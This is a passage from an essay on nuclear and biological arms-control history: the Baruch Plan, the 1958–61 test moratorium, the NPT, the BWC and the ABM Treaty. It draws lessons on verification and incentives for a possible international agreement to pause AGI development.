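The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order and called for destroying all bombs within three months. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. The United States found this just as unacceptable.

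The talks did not make either government want the bomb less. American officials believed the bomb made up for their shrinking army in Europe, and in one war plan they assumed that their monopoly would probably last until 1956. Stalin had committed to building a Soviet bomb after Hiroshima and did not want foreign inspectors in his country. Both countries continued their programmes during the negotiations. In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

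Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. They think an agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as rough equality between the two countries in both nuclear and conventional forces. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports a similar conclusion from RAND's *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (2025). According to the RAND study, Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and rivals will likewise reject an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.

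The American report on which Baruch based his plan had a good answer to the fear that an agreement might collapse. It proposed spreading the international authority's reactors and plants across several countries in a "strategic balance", so that no state would be far ahead if the system broke down. Daniel Kokotajlo's idea of putting American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada follows the same logic.

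Moscow also had reason to fear what inspectors might find. In 1949 the American military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum requiring the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed. Several American generals also favoured a preventive attack. Zaidi and Dafoe think the attack never came partly because Washington knew little about the Soviet programme and underrated it, and that credible information about Soviet progress could have made war more likely. Inspections that began before the two sides had agreed on anything else might have supplied that information.

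### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The halt that most resembles an AI pause began in November 1958, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons. They needed tests to develop smaller and more powerful warheads, but fallout had alarmed people around the world. All three had also just finished large series of tests, so at first they lost little by pausing.

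The three governments separately promised to stop testing while their diplomats in Geneva tried to negotiate a permanent ban. They signed no treaty and admitted no inspectors. Each relied on its own seismometers and air samples, which could detect a test in the atmosphere but might not distinguish a small underground one from an earthquake. The United States wanted about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory to settle doubtful cases, but the Soviet Union offered three.

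Historians know of no secret test of a full weapon by the United States, the Soviet Union or Britain during the testing moratorium of 1958–61, so in that sense it worked. But American scientists carried out several dozen experiments with tiny nuclear yields, mainly to check that warheads were safe. The moratorium also did not cover production, and the American stockpile roughly tripled while it lasted, from about 7,000 warheads to 22,000.

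At the end of August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It set off a bomb the next day and more than 50 within about two months, including the largest ever tested. Soviet laboratories must have prepared much of this series while the moratorium was still in force. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks but did not begin a large atmospheric series until April 1962. President Kennedy said he would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

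The Soviet Union broke no binding promise when it resumed nuclear testing in 1961. President Eisenhower had declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing, and France, which had never joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960. This makes the precedent more worrying, because a government can obey a halt completely while secretly preparing to resume, and gain several months on rivals that let their preparations lapse.

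In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect violations without entering another's territory. They kept testing underground. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, which harmed all of them, but did little to reduce their interest in better warheads.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

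In March 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes a more cautious forecast by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, who thought that eight more countries might acquire them by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had done so by then, and Israel did not admit it. India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa later built six bombs and then dismantled them. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them, according to *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager (2022).

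The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them. The other countries that joined promised not to acquire any, in return for help with civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate towards disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that members do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

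The treaty probably reduced many countries' desire for a bomb. A government had less to fear from going without one when it could see that its neighbour was under inspection. But the treaty was not the only reason countries went without. Sweden had largely given up its weapons plans before it signed, and West Germany and Japan could rely on American nuclear protection. Stafford and Trager think civilian assistance helped to persuade Egypt and Ukraine. Ukraine's experience also shows that security promises can fail. It gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory after Russia, the United States and Britain signed assurances in 1994, and Russia invaded it twenty years later.

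The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did much less where the incentive to build weapons stayed strong. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Iraq joined but ran a secret weapons programme. Inspectors uncovered it only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, because until then they had mostly visited sites that governments declared. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspections still made cheating harder. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe argue that Iran had much more trouble hiding its nuclear work because it had accepted obligations to be open before it began seeking weapons.

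The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop the race between the countries it allowed to keep their weapons. The combined American and Soviet arsenal kept growing until the mid-1980s. According to the RAND study, as Hatz reports it, the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in keeping the bomb from spreading. They cooperated to restrain other countries, which is easier than restraining themselves. MIRI's draft AI treaty has some of the same inequality between countries, but it would also require the two leading countries to stop racing, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty never achieved.

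### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The United States already had nuclear weapons for deterrence, germs were unpredictable on a battlefield, and further research might show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. James Fearon, in the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe, adds that an attacker has to keep its own people from getting sick. The incentive to race was therefore already weak for the United States when the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972.

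The Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its programme, much of it through Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories. The programme, which David Hoffman describes in *The Dead Hand*, employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Western governments began to learn its scale only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of the laboratories, defected to Britain.

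The Biological Weapons Convention is the clearest case of a ban under which the United States gave up a weapon while the Soviet Union kept pursuing it in secret. Ambition is one explanation, since a country that kept biological weapons after its rival had destroyed them would have a weapon the rival lacked. But many Soviet scientists believed, or had heard from their superiors, that the American renunciation was a trick, and without inspections the United States had no good way to prove them wrong. Fear can therefore lead a state to start a secret programme even when the other side is complying.

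### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to limit their defences against missiles. If either built a shield, the other would want more missiles to get through it, and might fear that its rival was planning to strike first and use the shield to stop the missiles that survived. The treaty allowed each country two defended sites with 100 interceptors apiece, which they cut to one in 1974. They checked compliance with satellites and promised not to interfere with each other's. Satellites were enough because a nationwide defence needs huge radars that take years to build.

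The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty probably came closest to removing the incentive to race, at least for the two countries that signed it. Each had come to doubt that it could build a missile defence the other could not overwhelm at lower cost. The United States closed its only missile-defence site in 1976, after a few months of full operation. In 1983, American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union admitted the violation six years later and agreed to take the radar down. The United States could spend those years protesting because one misplaced radar could not have overturned the nuclear balance.

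Competition in offensive weapons continued. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries added warheads. Research on defences also continued, most visibly under Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" programme.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted 30 years. The United States withdrew in 2002, mainly because it wanted a limited defence that might work against smaller arsenals, such as the one North Korea was trying to build. Fearon thinks the withdrawal helped prompt Russia's work on the Poseidon torpedo.

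### What separated success from failure

| Agreement | Means of checking | Value of what states gave up | Effect on the wish to have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Intrusive inspections, never begun | Very high | None |
| Test moratorium | Distant sensors | Low at first, then rising | Little, and one side prepared to resume |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Inspectors at civilian sites | High for a few states, lower for most | Fell in many states without the bomb, but not in those with it |
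| Biological Weapons Convention | None | Low for the United States, higher in Soviet eyes | Already low in Washington, and possibly higher in Moscow |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Satellites | Low while both doubted that defences would work | Fell for about 30 years |

How much a state valued the weapon it gave up seems to have mattered most. Agreements lasted when most of the parties believed they could be safe without the weapon, and failed when a party thought it needed the weapon to survive. Inspections could not convince a state that it was safe without a weapon, but they could help it stay convinced. American and Soviet leaders could keep trusting the missile defence treaty because they could see each other's radars. Soviet scientists could not see inside American laboratories, and many assumed that weapons work was continuing there.

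West Germany and Japan relied on American security guarantees instead of building nuclear weapons, which suggests that a country asked to give up AGI will want to know who would protect it if another country cheated. The protector must be able to help and willing to take risks to do so. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s in return for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, but when Russia invaded in 2014, neither of the other two sent troops to defend it.

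Sharing technology can also persuade a rival to stay out of a race, even where payments would fail. Stafford and Trager model a race in which the leader can either pay the laggard to stay out or share some of its discoveries. Regular payments fail because the leader no longer needs to pay once it is far enough ahead, and a laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks the agreement, which gives the leader a reason to keep it. When the prize for winning is high, this works only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. An AI agreement that shared medical or scientific systems might therefore last longer than one that promised China or Russia money.

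The number of capable states mattered less than one might expect. The missile defence treaty needed only two signatures, and France's nuclear tests added to the strain on a testing moratorium among three other states. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty held up even though dozens of states were capable of building a bomb, because most had only weak reasons to want one and the superpowers worked together to press the rest not to build one.

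### Where AGI is a harder case

A country can have modern hospitals, factories and banks without nuclear weapons, but it might fall behind in all of them without advanced AI, so many more people at home would want to leave an AI agreement than a nuclear one. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn add that a state either has the bomb or does not, and that even an old, crude one transforms its position. The value of AI, by contrast, rises continuously, so a government could gain something from every small step past a limit, and its rivals might not agree on which step was worth a crisis.

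Zaidi and Dafoe argue that once a state can be sure of retaliating, more warheads add little to its security, so it can accept a limit. They see no obvious level at which more AI would stop being useful. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect a country that came second in AI, there may be such a level for national survival, but not for economic growth or conventional war.

States would also find AI inspections harder to accept than nuclear ones. Vaynman and Volpe note that an inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about a country's army, but they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where nobody can verify a limit without exposing economic or military secrets. Their objection applies less to a limit on large training runs, because inspectors could begin by counting chips.

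AI has not yet had a disaster that makes its danger obvious to everyone, as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. Röhrlich cautions in *Can Nuclear History Serve as a Laboratory for the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the shock of 1945 does not by itself explain non-proliferation. The Baruch Plan failed within 18 months of Hiroshima, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came more than 20 years after the bombing, which supports her argument.

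### Where AGI may be easier

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, suggests that an international structure like the nuclear one may suit AI that poses serious risks, requires substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. Training the most advanced models fits this description fairly well because it needs many rare chips. Hatz cites a study by Mauricio Baker, who thinks that verifying an AI treaty could become no harder than verifying past nuclear ones, provided that inspectors concentrate on hardware and governments prepare the methods in advance. But chips, unlike nuclear material, give off no radiation to help inspectors find them. A thief could also copy a stolen model as often as he likes, so the comparison with uranium fits the training of new models much better than the spread of finished ones.

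An AGI moratorium could also be better timed than the Baruch Plan, which asked the Soviet Union to trust a country that already had the bomb. If a moratorium began before anyone had AGI, no government would have to surrender a monopoly or live under one while the agreement took effect. That advantage disappears if governments wait to negotiate until one country is about to build AGI.

The strongest reason for optimism is that losing control of AGI would harm the country that caused it, which gives governments a more selfish reason to hold back than they had with nuclear weapons. The nearest precedents, nuclear fallout and biological weapons, are not very reassuring. When fallout threatened everyone, the nuclear powers found a way to keep testing without most of it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed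 contaminated meat and continued the programme. A government may accept a danger it believes it can contain, even after an accident, and leaders who trust their own AI researchers could easily believe they can contain AGI.

According to Hatz, the RAND study describes a broad agreement on AI as unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what "AI stability" means and what they would gain from collective restraint. The history of missile defence shows that enemies can come to share such an idea. When McNamara told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967 that defences would fuel the arms race, Kosygin rejected the argument, insisting that defending one's people was moral. Five years later the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Soviet leaders had time to change their minds because missile defences took many years to build, whereas AI companies release better models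 every few months.
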